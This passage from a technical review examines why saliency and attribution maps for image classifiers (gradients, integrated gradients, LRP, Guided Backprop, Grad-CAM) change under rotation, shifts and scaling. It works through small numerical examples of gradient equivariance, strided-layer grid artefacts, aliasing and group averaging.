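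Grad-CAM++ was among the most stable methods when the prediction stayed the same, but it came last in the combined score. A method with a consistency of 0.8 would get a combined score of only 44 percent if its sensitivity were 0.3. Grad-CAM also scored low on the bird dataset, with 44.01 percent on ResNet50 compared with 60.05 percent for integrated gradients. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM highlights areas too large to reflect the small differences between species. Grad-CAM still had the highest average consistency of the seven methods, and consistency is the part of the score that measures stability.

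Daroya and colleagues also found that small and large geometric changes gave about the same results, averaged over all methods. This fits the steep early fall in the stability of Tětková and Hansen's gradient maps, although the two studies share only one method.

### Comparing the rankings

The studies agree that Grad-CAM's maps are stable on convolutional networks, and that methods differ greatly in stability even on the same network. Tětková and Hansen's study shares only integrated gradients with COSE and only Guided Backprop with Raatikainen and Rahtu's study. None of these studies compares Grad-CAM with LRP under geometric changes, so it is unclear whether Grad-CAM is more stable than EpsilonPlusFlat or only coarser.

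The scores cannot be compared across studies to rank the methods because each study uses a different score. Guided Backprop on a ResNet50 scored 0.866 under scaling in the first study and 0.473 under cropping in the second, but both scores could come from the same degree of stability. To settle the ranking, a study would have to run all the methods on the same images and smooth the maps to a common resolution.

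The grain study comes closest to replicating the original, but the two share a lead author and a scoring method. The grain results support EpsilonPlusFlat more strongly than Guided Backprop.

### Vision transformers

The two studies that included transformers had different results. In Raatikainen and Rahtu's crop test, every method was less stable on the transformers than on the convolutional networks. Daroya and colleagues found higher combined scores on transformers for every method. Grad-CAM, for example, averaged 68.7 percent on ViT-B/16 and 58.5 percent on ResNet50 across the five datasets. This only partly conflicts with the crop test, because the transformers' advantage came largely from sensitivity. On consistency alone, the convolutional networks were slightly ahead for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

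The proposed explanations, which neither study tested, contradict each other more directly. Daroya and colleagues suggest that transformers produce better maps because attention gives them a global view of the image, while Raatikainen and Rahtu suggest that transformer maps are less stable because the later layers draw on more local information than those of a ResNet50.

Guided Backprop's low scores on the transformers may simply be due to the software used. The method changes the backward pass at ReLUs, but ViT-B/32 and Swin-T normally use a smoother function, GELU. Software that alters only ReLUs would therefore return plain gradients for these networks. If that happened here, the correlations of 0.132 and 0.107 are for plain gradients rather than Guided Backprop.

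As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of Tětková and Hansen's test using vision transformers. The closest large comparison, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026), tested 13 methods on a ResNet50 and seven transformer-based networks. It measured max-sensitivity under small input perturbations, not stability under rotation or scaling, and did not include Guided Backprop.

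The results of Nishankar and colleagues depend strongly on the architecture. Grad-CAM's max-sensitivity, where lower values mean more stable maps, was 0.27 on ResNet50, 0.20 on the transformer Swin-B and 1.94 on ViT-B/16. Plain gradients scored 0.77 on ResNet50 and 2.69 on ViT-B/16. AttnLRP, a form of LRP with special rules for attention, scored 0.93 on ViT-B/16, so LRP was again more stable than gradients. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, was the most stable method on that network, at 0.09, but it was poor at locating the object. These figures may not predict stability under geometric changes, because Guided Backprop behaved differently under rotation and small perturbations in the grain study.

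*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a geometric change, in which an image was rotated by 5 degrees and shifted by 20 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically. On a vision transformer, the maps from AttnLRP and from LeGrad, a method based on attention gradients, highlighted different features before and after the change. The paper uses this example to introduce its own method, also called DAVE, whose map stayed consistent. DAVE averages over small spatial changes of the image and realigns the results, so its maps should be more stable under such changes by design.

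## What a symmetric classifier implies for its gradient

If a classifier's score stayed exactly the same whenever the image moved, then by the chain rule its gradient map would move with the image, and averaging like DAVE's would be unnecessary. But real classifiers are only roughly symmetric, and a small asymmetry in the score can produce a large asymmetry in the gradient.

### From an unchanged score to a moving map

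Let f be the class score and x the image, written as a list of pixel values. Let T be a linear change, which makes each pixel of the new image Tx a weighted sum of the pixels of x. Suppose that f(Tx) = f(x) for every x. The equation then also holds if we add a small change h to the image:

f(Tx + Th) = f(x + h).

To a first approximation, h changes the left side by ∇f(Tx)·Th and the right side by ∇f(x)·h. These must be equal for every h, which gives

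Tᵀ∇f(Tx) = ∇f(x).

Here Tᵀ is the transpose of T, the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. If T is invertible, it follows that

∇f(Tx) = (T⁻¹)ᵀ∇f(x).

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this rule and work out its consequences for saliency maps. The inverse transpose of T generally differs from T, so the gradient does not change in the same way as the image. The two matrices are equal if T is orthogonal, meaning that its transpose is its inverse. Every permutation of the pixels is orthogonal, including flips, 90-degree turns of a square image and wrap-around shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Under these changes, the gradient map of a perfectly symmetric classifier is exactly equivariant. This remains true if the map keeps only the largest absolute value of the three colour channels at each pixel, because a pixel's three values move together.

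A row of four pixels and a classifier with one convolutional filter are enough to check the rule. The classifier subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour, applies a ReLU to each difference and adds up the results. The first pixel counts as the right-hand neighbour of the last. For the image (5, 2, 0, 1), the differences are 3, 2, −1 and −4, so the score is 5. Only the first two ReLUs are active, so near this image the score equals (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₃) = x₁ − x₃, and the gradient is (1, 0, −1, 0).

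Shifting the image one place to the right gives (1, 5, 2, 0). The differences are now −4, 3, 2 and −1, and the score is still 5. Near this image the score equals x₂ − x₄, so the gradient is (0, 1, 0, −1), which is the old gradient shifted one place to the right.

The derivation needs f(Tx) = f(x) for all images close to x, not just for the photographs in a test set. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) describe how a network can recognise important features in only one orientation and still be invariant on a set of images, if those features appear in several orientations in every image. Suppose every photograph shows two birds facing each other, and the network detects only birds that face left. It detects one bird in the photograph and the other in the mirror image, so the score is the same but the gradient map correctly marks a different bird.

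### Rotation by 18 degrees and changes of size

An 18-degree rotation is not a permutation of the pixels, because interpolation mixes neighbouring pixel values. A quarter-pixel shift is a simpler example. With linear interpolation, each new pixel is 0.75 times one old pixel plus 0.25 times its neighbour. This leaves areas of constant brightness unchanged but halves the amplitude of a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1, since 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

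The inverse transpose instead doubles the pattern. If the gradient of a perfectly symmetric classifier contained such a pattern, it would be twice as strong after the shift, while realigning the original map would halve it there. The two maps would then differ by a factor of four in their finest detail, even though neither the classifier nor the attribution method is at fault. A half-pixel shift removes the alternating pattern completely, so T has no inverse in that case.

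Two photographs that differ only in the corners that a rotation pushes out of the frame become identical after the rotation. If f(Tx) = f(x) held for every image, both photographs would have to get the same score, so the classifier could not use the lost corners, whereas an ordinary classifier can.

Scaling has a related problem. Suppose software doubles the size of an image by copying each pixel into a 2 by 2 block. The form of the rule without the inverse, Tᵀ∇f(Tx) = ∇f(x), still holds, so the four gradients in a block add up to the gradient of the original pixel, but the rule doesn't determine each gradient's value. A gradient of 0.4 could become four gradients of 0.1, or one of 0.4 and three of zero. The realigned original map would have four equal values in the block, which matches the first case but not the second.

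Crabbé and van der Schaar used two networks designed for rotations in steps of 45 degrees, but tested them only on quarter turns and reflections, to avoid the artefacts of a 45-degree rotation.

### Methods that use pixel values or a reference image

Input times gradient moves with the image under a permutation of the pixels, because each pixel's value and gradient move to the same new place. An orthogonal change that mixes pixels generally does not preserve the products of value and gradient, so orthogonality alone does not guarantee that the map moves with the image.

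Integrated gradients also needs a reference image that looks the same after the change. Transforming the straight path from the reference to x then gives the straight path from the reference to Tx, so the gradient rule applies at every point along it. A black image meets this condition for flips, quarter turns and wrap-around shifts. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove the same guarantee, under the same two conditions, for methods that replace one pixel at a time with its reference value and measure the drop in score.

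Gradient Shap, a relative of integrated gradients, loses the guarantee because it uses a random reference. Crabbé and van der Schaar show five small images of clothing for which an invariant classifier gave the same prediction before and after a shift, but the cosine similarity between the realigned Gradient Shap maps was only 0.06 to 0.21. They picked these examples to illustrate failure, so the values are not typical.

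### Why Guided Backprop and LRP need symmetric layers

The gradient depends only on the function f, not on the layers that compute it. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and show that LRP lacks it. LRP can produce different maps for two networks that have the same output for every input. An invariant output is therefore not enough to make LRP maps equivariant.

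LRP scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs, even when the output is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) studies an LRP rule that splits the score of a product equally between its two factors. Suppose the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, so their product is 24. If the network computes the product as (x₁x₂)x₃, the third input gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), the first input gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

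The product of the three numbers is the same in any order, so we can treat them as an image and shift them to the right with wrap-around, from (2, 3, 4) to (4, 2, 3). The map for a network that computes (x₁x₂)x₃ stays at (6, 6, 12), because the third position gets 12 both times. An equivariant map would have shifted to (12, 6, 6). The gradient does shift, from (12, 8, 6) to (6, 12, 8).

Guided Backprop can fail in the same way. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a network could compute the sum x₁ + x₂ as ReLU(x₁) + 1 − ReLU(1 − x₂). The gradient is 1 for both pixels, but Guided Backprop blocks negative values, including the −1 passed back to the second ReLU. The map is therefore (1, 0) for every image, and swapping the two pixels does not change it. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same effect to build a network whose output falls as one input rises, but Guided Backprop always gives that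 input a score of zero.

Large networks can have the same problem. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) adds a layer to a VGG19 so that the new contributions cancel and the output stays the same. LRP with the z⁺ rule, which passes scores back only through positive contributions, then moves nearly all the map to parts of the image that cannot affect the class score. This construction is deliberate, so it proves that the problem is possible but not that it is common.

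Saliency maps are equivariant if every layer respects the symmetry. When the image shifts, each feature map shifts with it, so the unit at each new position receives the same inputs as the unit at the old position did. A backward rule that uses only these values and the shared weights then divides the scores in the same proportions as before, so the whole saliency map shifts too. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) prove this in *HiLRP* for a form of LRP designed for vision transformers. Their theorem requires the class score to be invariant and every layer to be equivariant.

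An invariant network need not have such layers. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) points out that a network can be invariant even if neither its feature extractor nor its final classifier has the symmetry. Bökman and Kahl give an example in which the first layer reads only the first of two pixels and the second layer multiplies the result by zero. The output is always zero, so swapping the pixels does not change it, but the first layer treats them differently. They also prove that a two-layer network must have symmetric layers if its output respects the symmetry, its weight matrices are invertible, and it has as many hidden units as inputs and outputs.

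Trained networks come fairly close to symmetry, at least for horizontal flips. Bökman and Kahl trained a VGG11 on small photographs, with a penalty for giving an image and its mirror image different outputs. Almost every filter in its first layer was either symmetric or had a mirrored twin. Flipping the image swaps the twins' feature maps, but this doesn't make the saliency map less stable, because the backward rule treats both twins the same way. A network trained on randomly flipped images without the penalty also had mirrored pairs, but they matched less closely. Bökman and Kahl did not study rotations.

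The gradient needs weaker conditions than LRP for perfect equivariance, but LRP can be much more stable when the layers are only roughly symmetric. Nishankar and colleagues shifted the input images of Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, by whole multiples of the window size. The network's values still drifted by about 7 percent. After realignment, the LRP maps had a Spearman correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map.

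### Experiments on invariant classifiers

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested attribution methods on classifiers built to be invariant. Their data include more than images:

| Dataset | Input | Change | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | Heartbeats of 187 time steps | Wrap-around shifts in time | Convolutional network |
| Mutagenicity | Molecules | Reordering the atoms | Graph neural network |
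| ModelNet40 | Objects made of 1,000 points | Reordering the points | Deep Set |
| IMDb | Film reviews | Reordering the words | Bag-of-words network |
| FashionMNIST | Small images of clothing | Horizontal and vertical shifts | Convolutional network |
| CIFAR100 and STL10 | Small photographs | Quarter turns and reflections | WideResNet |

The classifiers for the first five datasets are exactly invariant. The two convolutional networks achieve this with wrap-around padding and a final layer that averages each feature map over all positions. The results agreed with the theory. On the molecules and point clouds, for instance, only the attribution methods with a random reference fell clearly short of a perfect equivariance score.

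The WideResNets are only approximately invariant, because training can break the symmetry that their design favours. In one of them, the gradient lost its equivariance during training while the predictions stayed almost invariant. The other attribution methods that Crabbé and van der Schaar tested also did much worse on these networks than on the exactly invariant ones.

They found a similar loss in convolutional networks without the final averaging layer. These networks feed every position of the last feature maps into a dense layer, which can give each position its own weights. Training on randomly shifted copies made one version's predictions almost invariant, but its attribution maps were still clearly less equivariant. These networks also use max-pooling with a window of 2, which the invariant networks lack, so the dense layer may not be the only cause.

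Methods that use more than the gradient at a single image retained some stability. When Crabbé and van der Schaar applied the STL10 network to similar photographs from another source, the average cosine similarity under quarter turns and reflections was 0.87 for integrated gradients and 0.81 for Gradient Shap. Integrated gradients did far worse under rotation in Tětková and Hansen's test, but their network had no built-in rotational symmetry, and their rotations required interpolation.

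Crabbé and van der Schaar derive five guidelines from these results. Two apply directly to saliency maps. Developers should use a reference that does not change under the symmetry, and they should not assume that a method that is stable on an exactly invariant model will also be stable on an almost invariant one. Two more concern other kinds of explanation, which should be invariant instead of equivariant. Some list the training examples that influenced a prediction, and others detect concepts such as "vehicle" in the network's internal values. When these explanations use internal values, developers should take those values from an invariant layer. The remaining guideline is to average explanations over the symmetry, but only if the model is invariant.

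### Why near-invariance guarantees little

A function can change very little while its slope changes a great deal. Let t be the value of one pixel, between 0 and 1, and suppose the class score rises with t at a slope of 1. Adding 0.01 sin(1000t) to the score changes it by at most 0.01, but changes the slope by 10 cos(1000t), so the slope varies between −9 and 11. The added term repeats each time t increases by 0.0063, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

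Such a ripple can stop a gradient map from being equivariant. For example, a two-pixel classifier with the score x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000x₁) gives the image (0, 0.5) a score of 0.500 and a gradient of (11, 1). Swapping the two pixels lowers the score only slightly, to 0.495, but the gradient becomes (−7.8, 1). An equivariant gradient would be (1, 11).

Methods that compare scores over larger steps are safer in this example. Setting a pixel to black and measuring the drop in score uses two scores, each nearly symmetric, and no slope. Integrated gradients smooths out the ripple by averaging along its path from black. Its map changes from (0, 0.5) to (0.495, 0), which is almost exactly equivariant. However, its poor result on Tětková and Hansen's rotated photographs suggests that real networks have irregularities that such averaging does not remove.

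Stable probabilities are an even weaker guarantee, because most attribution methods start from the class score. A rotation that adds the same amount to all of an image's class scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount varies from image to image, the gradient rule fails for the class score. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) accordingly measures the invariance of the probabilities and of the class scores separately. It also compares realigned saliency maps to see whether the network uses the same features after the change. This comparison calls for caution if the maps are gradients, because the ripple example shows that they can disagree even when the network depends on the image in nearly the same way.

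For one of the almost invariant heartbeat networks, Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared the maps' equivariance with their sensitivity to small perturbations of the input. Across examples, more sensitive maps tended to be less equivariant, but the correlation was only −0.62 for integrated gradients and between −0.23 and −0.48 for the other four methods.

### Averaging maps over a symmetry group

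A symmetry group is a set of changes that includes the reverse of each change and the result of doing any two in succession. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Rotations between −18 and 18 degrees do not, because two rotations of 18 degrees make 36. If a method's maps are not stable under a group G, one remedy is to compute a map for every transformed copy of the image and average the results.

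Crabbé and van der Schaar propose the plain average,

e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(gx),

where |G| is the number of changes g in the group. The result is invariant, because transforming x only changes the order of the terms in the sum. This suits an explanation that should stay the same, such as a list of influential training examples. In their experiments with concept detectors, invariance rose steadily as they included more transformed copies and was perfect once they included all of them.

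For a saliency map under geometric changes, the plain average is the wrong choice. In the four-pixel example, the gradient map (1, 0, −1, 0) moves correctly with the image, and its average over all four shifts is (0, 0, 0, 0). The average has lost all information about position. The remedy is to undo each change before averaging:

e_eq(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹e(gx).

Each term in the example is then (1, 0, −1, 0), and so is the average. This second average is exactly equivariant for any original method. If we replace x with hx, where h is another change in the group, and write k for gh, then g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹, and the sum becomes h applied to the average for x. *Equivariant and Invariant Reynolds Networks* (2021) defines both kinds of average for functions in general.

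A map can be exactly equivariant and still be misleading. For the two-pixel classifier with the ripple, averaging the gradients in this way gives (6, −3.4) for the image (0, 0.5) and (−3.4, 6) for the swapped image. The maps now match, but each suggests that one pixel lowers the score, although without the ripple both pixels raise it equally. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) argues that averaging gradients over a group suppresses their rapid variations, but most of the ripple remains here because the average covers only two images.

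The amount of computation grows with the size of the group, because every copy of the image needs its own map. For gradients, each map takes one forward and one backward pass. A horizontal flip needs two maps, quarter turns combined with reflections need eight, and all the wrap-around shifts of a 224 by 224 pixel image would need 50,176. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (2024) notes that such sums can require too much computation to be practical. Using a random sample of the changes takes less computation but makes the map only approximately equivariant.

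*Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) reduces the computation without losing exactness by averaging over a small subset of the group that depends on the input. For example, a function can be made to ignore a constant added to every number in a list by subtracting the list's mean first, instead of averaging over all possible constants.

An averaged gradient map can describe a different classifier from the original. For permutations, it is exactly the gradient of a classifier that averages the class score over all transformed copies of the image. If the original classifier is invariant, the two classifiers are the same, and averaging can only remove faults of the attribution method. If the original relies on the head when a bird is upright and on the branch when it is upside down, the averaged map marks both in every orientation and misdescribes each prediction.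 Even for invariant models, Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer a method that is stable by design and treat averaging as a second choice.

Developers could also use the averaged classifier for predictions, so that the map describes the model that makes them. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) shows that averaging a model over a group cannot raise its expected squared error if the correct answers have the symmetry and every transformed version of an input is equally likely. Mirror images of everyday photographs roughly meet the second condition, but upside-down ones do not.

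## Why plain gradient maps change when the object moves

A gradient map shows the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel, and that slope can jump while the score barely changes. In the two-pixel classifier, an artificial ripple caused the jump. In ordinary convolutional networks, the slope can jump because ReLUs switch on and off as the image changes, and because strided and pooling layers treat neighbouring pixels unequally. Researchers have measured both effects in gradients, but rarely by moving an image and realigning the maps. We can therefore only infer how much each effect contributes to the low scores of gradient maps in Tětková and Hansen's test.

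### Three maps from the same slopes

Let f be the class score, xᵢ the i-th pixel value and x′ the reference image. The three methods give that pixel value the following scores:

- Gradient: ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ
- Input times gradient: xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ
- Integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the last formula, α runs from 0 at the reference image to 1 at the photograph. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at several points along the way.

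The first two methods depend on the gradient at a single image. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at many images, but with a black reference these are all dimmed copies of the photograph, with the object in the same place. If the gradient stays constant along the path from black to the photograph, integrated gradients gives the same map as input times gradient. This always happens in a ReLU network without bias terms, because dimming the image scales every unit's input by the same factor and so turns no unit on or off.

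### How a small change replaces the slope

For a given pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, a network without pooling only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so the class score is a linear function, f(x) = w·x + b. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) calls the set of images that share a pattern a "linear region". The gradient is w everywhere within a region. At the border, a ReLU switches on or off and w jumps to a new value, although the score changes continuously. Max-pooling adds borders where a different pixel in the window becomes the largest.

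Two pixels and two ReLUs are enough to show how a small change in the image can change the gradient map. Suppose the score is ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) + ReLU(4x₂ − 3x₁). At the image (0.6, 0.5), both units are active, the score is 1.0 and the gradient is (0, 2). Brightening the first pixel to 0.7 switches off the second unit. The score rises only to 1.1, but the gradient becomes (3, −2). The first pixel now has the larger gradient, and the second pixel's gradient has changed sign.

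In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed how such jumps build up with depth. They took networks with random weights and a single input, and computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced input values between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

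They explain this by counting paths from an input to the output, each passing through one unit per layer. If every unit on a path is active, the path contributes the product of its weights to the gradient; otherwise it contributes nothing. Suppose that half the units in each layer are active for one image, half are active for another, and a quarter are active for both. A unit that is active for the first image then has a 1/2 chance of being active for the second, so a path through L layers that is active for the first has a 1/2ᴸ chance of being active for the second. With random weights, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so only shared paths make the two gradients alike. The correlation between the gradients is therefore 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

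Residual networks such as ResNet50 lose this similarity more slowly, because skip connections carry values past some of the layers. For residual networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, Balduzzi and colleagues derive a correlation that falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, so it would be about 0.1 at 100 layers.

These results apply to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. They proved the results for fully connected layers, but also observed the same effect in untrained convolutional networks on real images. The assumption about active units also fits two unrelated images better than a photograph and a slightly rotated copy, which should share far more active units. But depth can magnify even small differences. If 95 percent of the active units in each layer stay active, the same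 path count gives a correlation of 0.44 for a plain 16-layer network and 0.08 for a 50-layer one.

When an object moves, the relevant comparison is between each unit and the unit at the corresponding new position. If every layer has stride 1 and the image wraps around at its borders, the whole pattern of active units shifts with the object, and so does the gradient map, however deep the network is. Shattering therefore occurs only after something else disturbs the pattern. Rotation disturbs it because most filters respond differently to a tilted edge, while a shift disturbs it through downsampling and at the image borders.

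Trained networks also have gradients full of arbitrary detail. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of a ResNet18 from different random starting weights. The copies had similar accuracies (87.4 to 89.1 percent), but their gradient maps for the same image differed widely. The average map was 0.59 times as strong as the variation around it, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.26 between the maps of two copies. The ratio was lower for two deeper networks. Woerl and colleagues did not move the images, but if chance in training determines so much of a map's detail, there is little reason to expect that detail to rotate with the object.

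### A grid pattern that stays in place

Strided layers can leave a pattern in the gradient that does not move with the object. For example, suppose a filter of width 3 with all weights equal to 1 is applied at stride 2 to a row of eight pixels whose ends wrap around. The filter covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7, and finally 7, 8 and 1. If the class score is the sum of the four outputs, each odd-numbered pixel counts twice and each even-numbered pixel once, so the gradient is (2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1).

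Suppose the object is two neighbouring pixels with a brightness of 1 on a black background. Wherever it lies, one of its pixels has weight 2 and the other has weight 1, so the score is always 3. If the object shifts one pixel to the right, the gradient map is still (2, 1, 2, 1, …), but shifting the original map to match the object's new position gives (1, 2, 1, 2, …). Every pixel that is above average in one map is below average in the other, so the Pearson correlation is −1. Cosine similarity is still 0.8 and barely reflects this mismatch. After a shift of two pixels, the Pearson correlation is 1 again.

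*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that the unevenness is greater in two dimensions than in one. A 3 by 3 filter at stride 2 covers some pixels four times, some twice and some once. If the filter's weights are all equal, the maps from before and after a shift, once realigned, correlate at −0.05 for a horizontal shift of one pixel and at −0.89 for a diagonal one.

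A correlation of −1 is extreme because this gradient contains only the grid. In a real map, the grid strengthens and weakens a signal that may move with the object. If that signal has random signs, the (2, 1, 2, 1) pattern only lowers the correlation to 0.8 after a one-pixel shift. One layer with mildly uneven coverage therefore cannot explain why gradient maps lose nearly all their correlation.

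Other layers have stronger effects. Learned weights are rarely equal, and they can produce a grid even if the filter covers every pixel exactly once. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 filter at stride 2 with three weights of 1 and one of −1. One pixel in every block of four gets a gradient of −1, and a horizontal shift of one pixel gives a correlation of −0.33. A 1 by 1 filter at stride 2 has a stronger effect still. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that it uses only a quarter of the positions, so the rest get no gradient through it. If a signal with random signs passed only through such a layer, its correlation after a one-pixel shift would be zero. ResNet50 contains such layers, but parallel layers can pass gradient to the skipped positions.

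Each downsampling step adds a coarser grid. ResNet50 halves the width of the image five times, so its coarsest grid repeats every 32 pixels. Tětková and Hansen's largest shift was only about 13 pixels, so every shift changed the object's position relative to at least one grid.

The best sign that the pattern stays in place comes from DeepDream, a program that generates pictures by repeatedly changing an image along a network's gradient. Odena and colleagues report severe artefacts when the network is always applied at the same position, and weaker ones when the position changes at every step. If the pattern moved with the picture, changing the position would not weaken it. However, they examined generated pictures and did not compare realigned saliency maps.

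### Max-pooling and fine detail

Max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest pixel in each window, so the gradient map depends on where the window borders fall. One example is a four-pixel image with the values (5, 9, 5, 2) and wrap-around edges, pooled in windows of two pixels at stride 2. The maxima are 9 and 5, the score is their sum, 14, and the gradient is (0, 1, 1, 0). Shifting the image one pixel to the right gives (2, 5, 9, 5). The maxima are now 5 and 9, so the score is still 14, but the 9 is in the same window as the 5 after it. That 5 loses its gradient, and the 5 before the 9 gains one. When the second map is shifted back to line up with the first, their correlation is 0.

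In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) traced fine detail in gradients through whole networks. They used the Fourier transform, which splits a map into wave patterns from coarse to fine, and averaged the results over 1,000 images. Gradient-based methods produced maps with more fine detail than methods that alter the image and observe how the output changes.

As the gradient passed backward through a ResNet50, the amount of fine detail in it jumped at the downsampling steps and stayed nearly level in between. An untrained ResNet50 showed much the same jumps, so the architecture causes them. Replacing the downsampling with average-pooling, which divides the gradient equally among the pixels in a window, made the gradient much smoother.

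That replacement covered both strided convolutions and max-pooling, so the ResNet50 result does not show which matters more. The VGG16 result is clearer because max-pooling is that network's only downsampling. Average-pooling reduced the fine detail there too. Max-pooling with stride 1 added less fine detail than max-pooling with stride 2. Increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

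Muzellec and colleagues did not test shifts or rotations, so the link to geometric stability is an inference from how strongly small misalignments affect fine detail.

### Aliasing in the forward pass

Average-pooling smooths the backward pass, but its output still depends on the object's position. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates the problem for max-pooling with the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). With windows of two and stride 2, max-pooling gives (0, 1, 0, 1), but it gives (1, 1, 1, 1) if the row shifts by one pixel. Average-pooling gives (0, 1, 0, 1) before the shift and 0.5 everywhere after it.

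In signal processing, this is called aliasing. When samples are too far apart to represent a fine pattern, it appears as a coarser one. This is why wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards. The standard remedy is to blur the signal before taking fewer samples.

Zhang measured how closely the feature maps of a VGG network followed shifts of small photographs. Before the first pooling step, the maps shifted exactly with the image. After it, they did so only for shifts by an even number of pixels, and each further pooling step doubled the required multiple. Max-pooling takes the maximum at every position and then keeps every second result, and Zhang inserted a blur between these two steps. In the example, this gives (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) before the shift and 0.75 everywhere after it, which are much closer to each other than the results without the blur. With the strongest blur, a ResNet50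 gave both images in a shifted pair the same classification 2.1 percentage points more often, and its accuracy also rose.

Aliasing connects the two causes of unstable gradients. A shift changes the values after downsampling, which switches ReLUs on or off in later layers, so the backward pass uses different paths. Each step follows from how the layers work, but Zhang measured only feature maps and predictions, not gradients.

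Blurring does not remove all aliasing, because ReLUs and similar functions create new fine detail. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) shifted images by half a pixel and compared the values inside ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The prediction stayed the same for 92 percent of images, but the values in every layer differed by more than half on average. Predictions can be quite stable even if the layers behind them are far from equivariant.

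They then built a version that replaces the usual activation function with a quadratic polynomial and filters out detail too fine for the grid. Its predictions stayed the same for every image under whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts with wrap-around. Accuracy fell from 82.1 to 81.0 percent, and training took about five times as long.

Michaeli and colleagues prove that the network's output is invariant to these shifts. They did not compute saliency maps, but by the chain rule this invariance implies that the network's gradient map must move exactly with the image for whole-pixel shifts. The proof does not cover rotation or scaling. An ordinary photograph that moves within its frame also loses content at one edge and gains some at the other.

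### Removing the pattern from the map

Developers can filter the gradient instead of changing the network. Muzellec and colleagues removed all detail finer than a cut-off from the gradient. For each network and method, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest faithfulness on 1,280 images, then tested it on 1,280 others. To measure faithfulness, they added pixels to a blank image in order of saliency, removed pixels from the photograph in the same order, and subtracted one probability score from the other. They also measured how much the map changed when they added random noise to the image.

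The table shows their results for ResNet50. Higher faithfulness is better, and a smaller change under noise means a more stable map.

| Method | Faithfulness | After filtering | Change under noise | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Input times gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

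Filtering made all four methods more faithful, but it had mixed effects on stability. Plain gradients became more stable, SmoothGrad hardly changed, and integrated gradients became slightly less stable. On a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, the faithfulness of gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.10.

The discarded detail seems to carry little information. When Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient to predict how the score would respond to small changes in the image, the filtered gradient did almost as well as the original. A filtered map is also coarser, so it should correlate better with the map of the shifted image once the two are realigned, but they did not test this.

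Herdt and colleagues remove the grid at the strided convolutions that cause it. At each one after the first, they take the gradient that the layer would normally pass back and average it with three copies, shifted by one pixel horizontally, vertically and diagonally. In the one-dimensional example, averaging (2, 1, 2, 1) with (1, 2, 1, 2) gives 1.5 everywhere, so the map is the same wherever the object is. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017) had earlier removed grids from heatmaps by using stride 1 throughout the backward pass.

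In a second approach, Herdt and colleagues trained a replacement for each strided layer. The replacement shrinks the feature map by smooth interpolation. The modified ResNet50 was almost as accurate as the original (76.05 versus 76.15 percent), and its maps were visibly less noisy. The researchers computed these maps for hidden layers and did not test them on shifted images.

The smoother maps were not clearly more faithful. Herdt and colleagues tested DeepLift, a method that compares each unit's value with its value for a reference image. With averaged gradients, the insertion score improved by 0.8 percent, but the deletion score, which should be low, rose by 16 percent. They suggest that downsampling may make the original network rely on some pixels more than others. This happens in the one-dimensional example, where brightening an odd-numbered pixel raises the score twice as much as brightening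 an even-numbered one. The map (2, 1, 2, 1) is therefore correct, even though it is unstable. The stable map of 1.5 everywhere would be correct only for a network that treats all positions alike.

### What SmoothGrad and integrated gradients can repair

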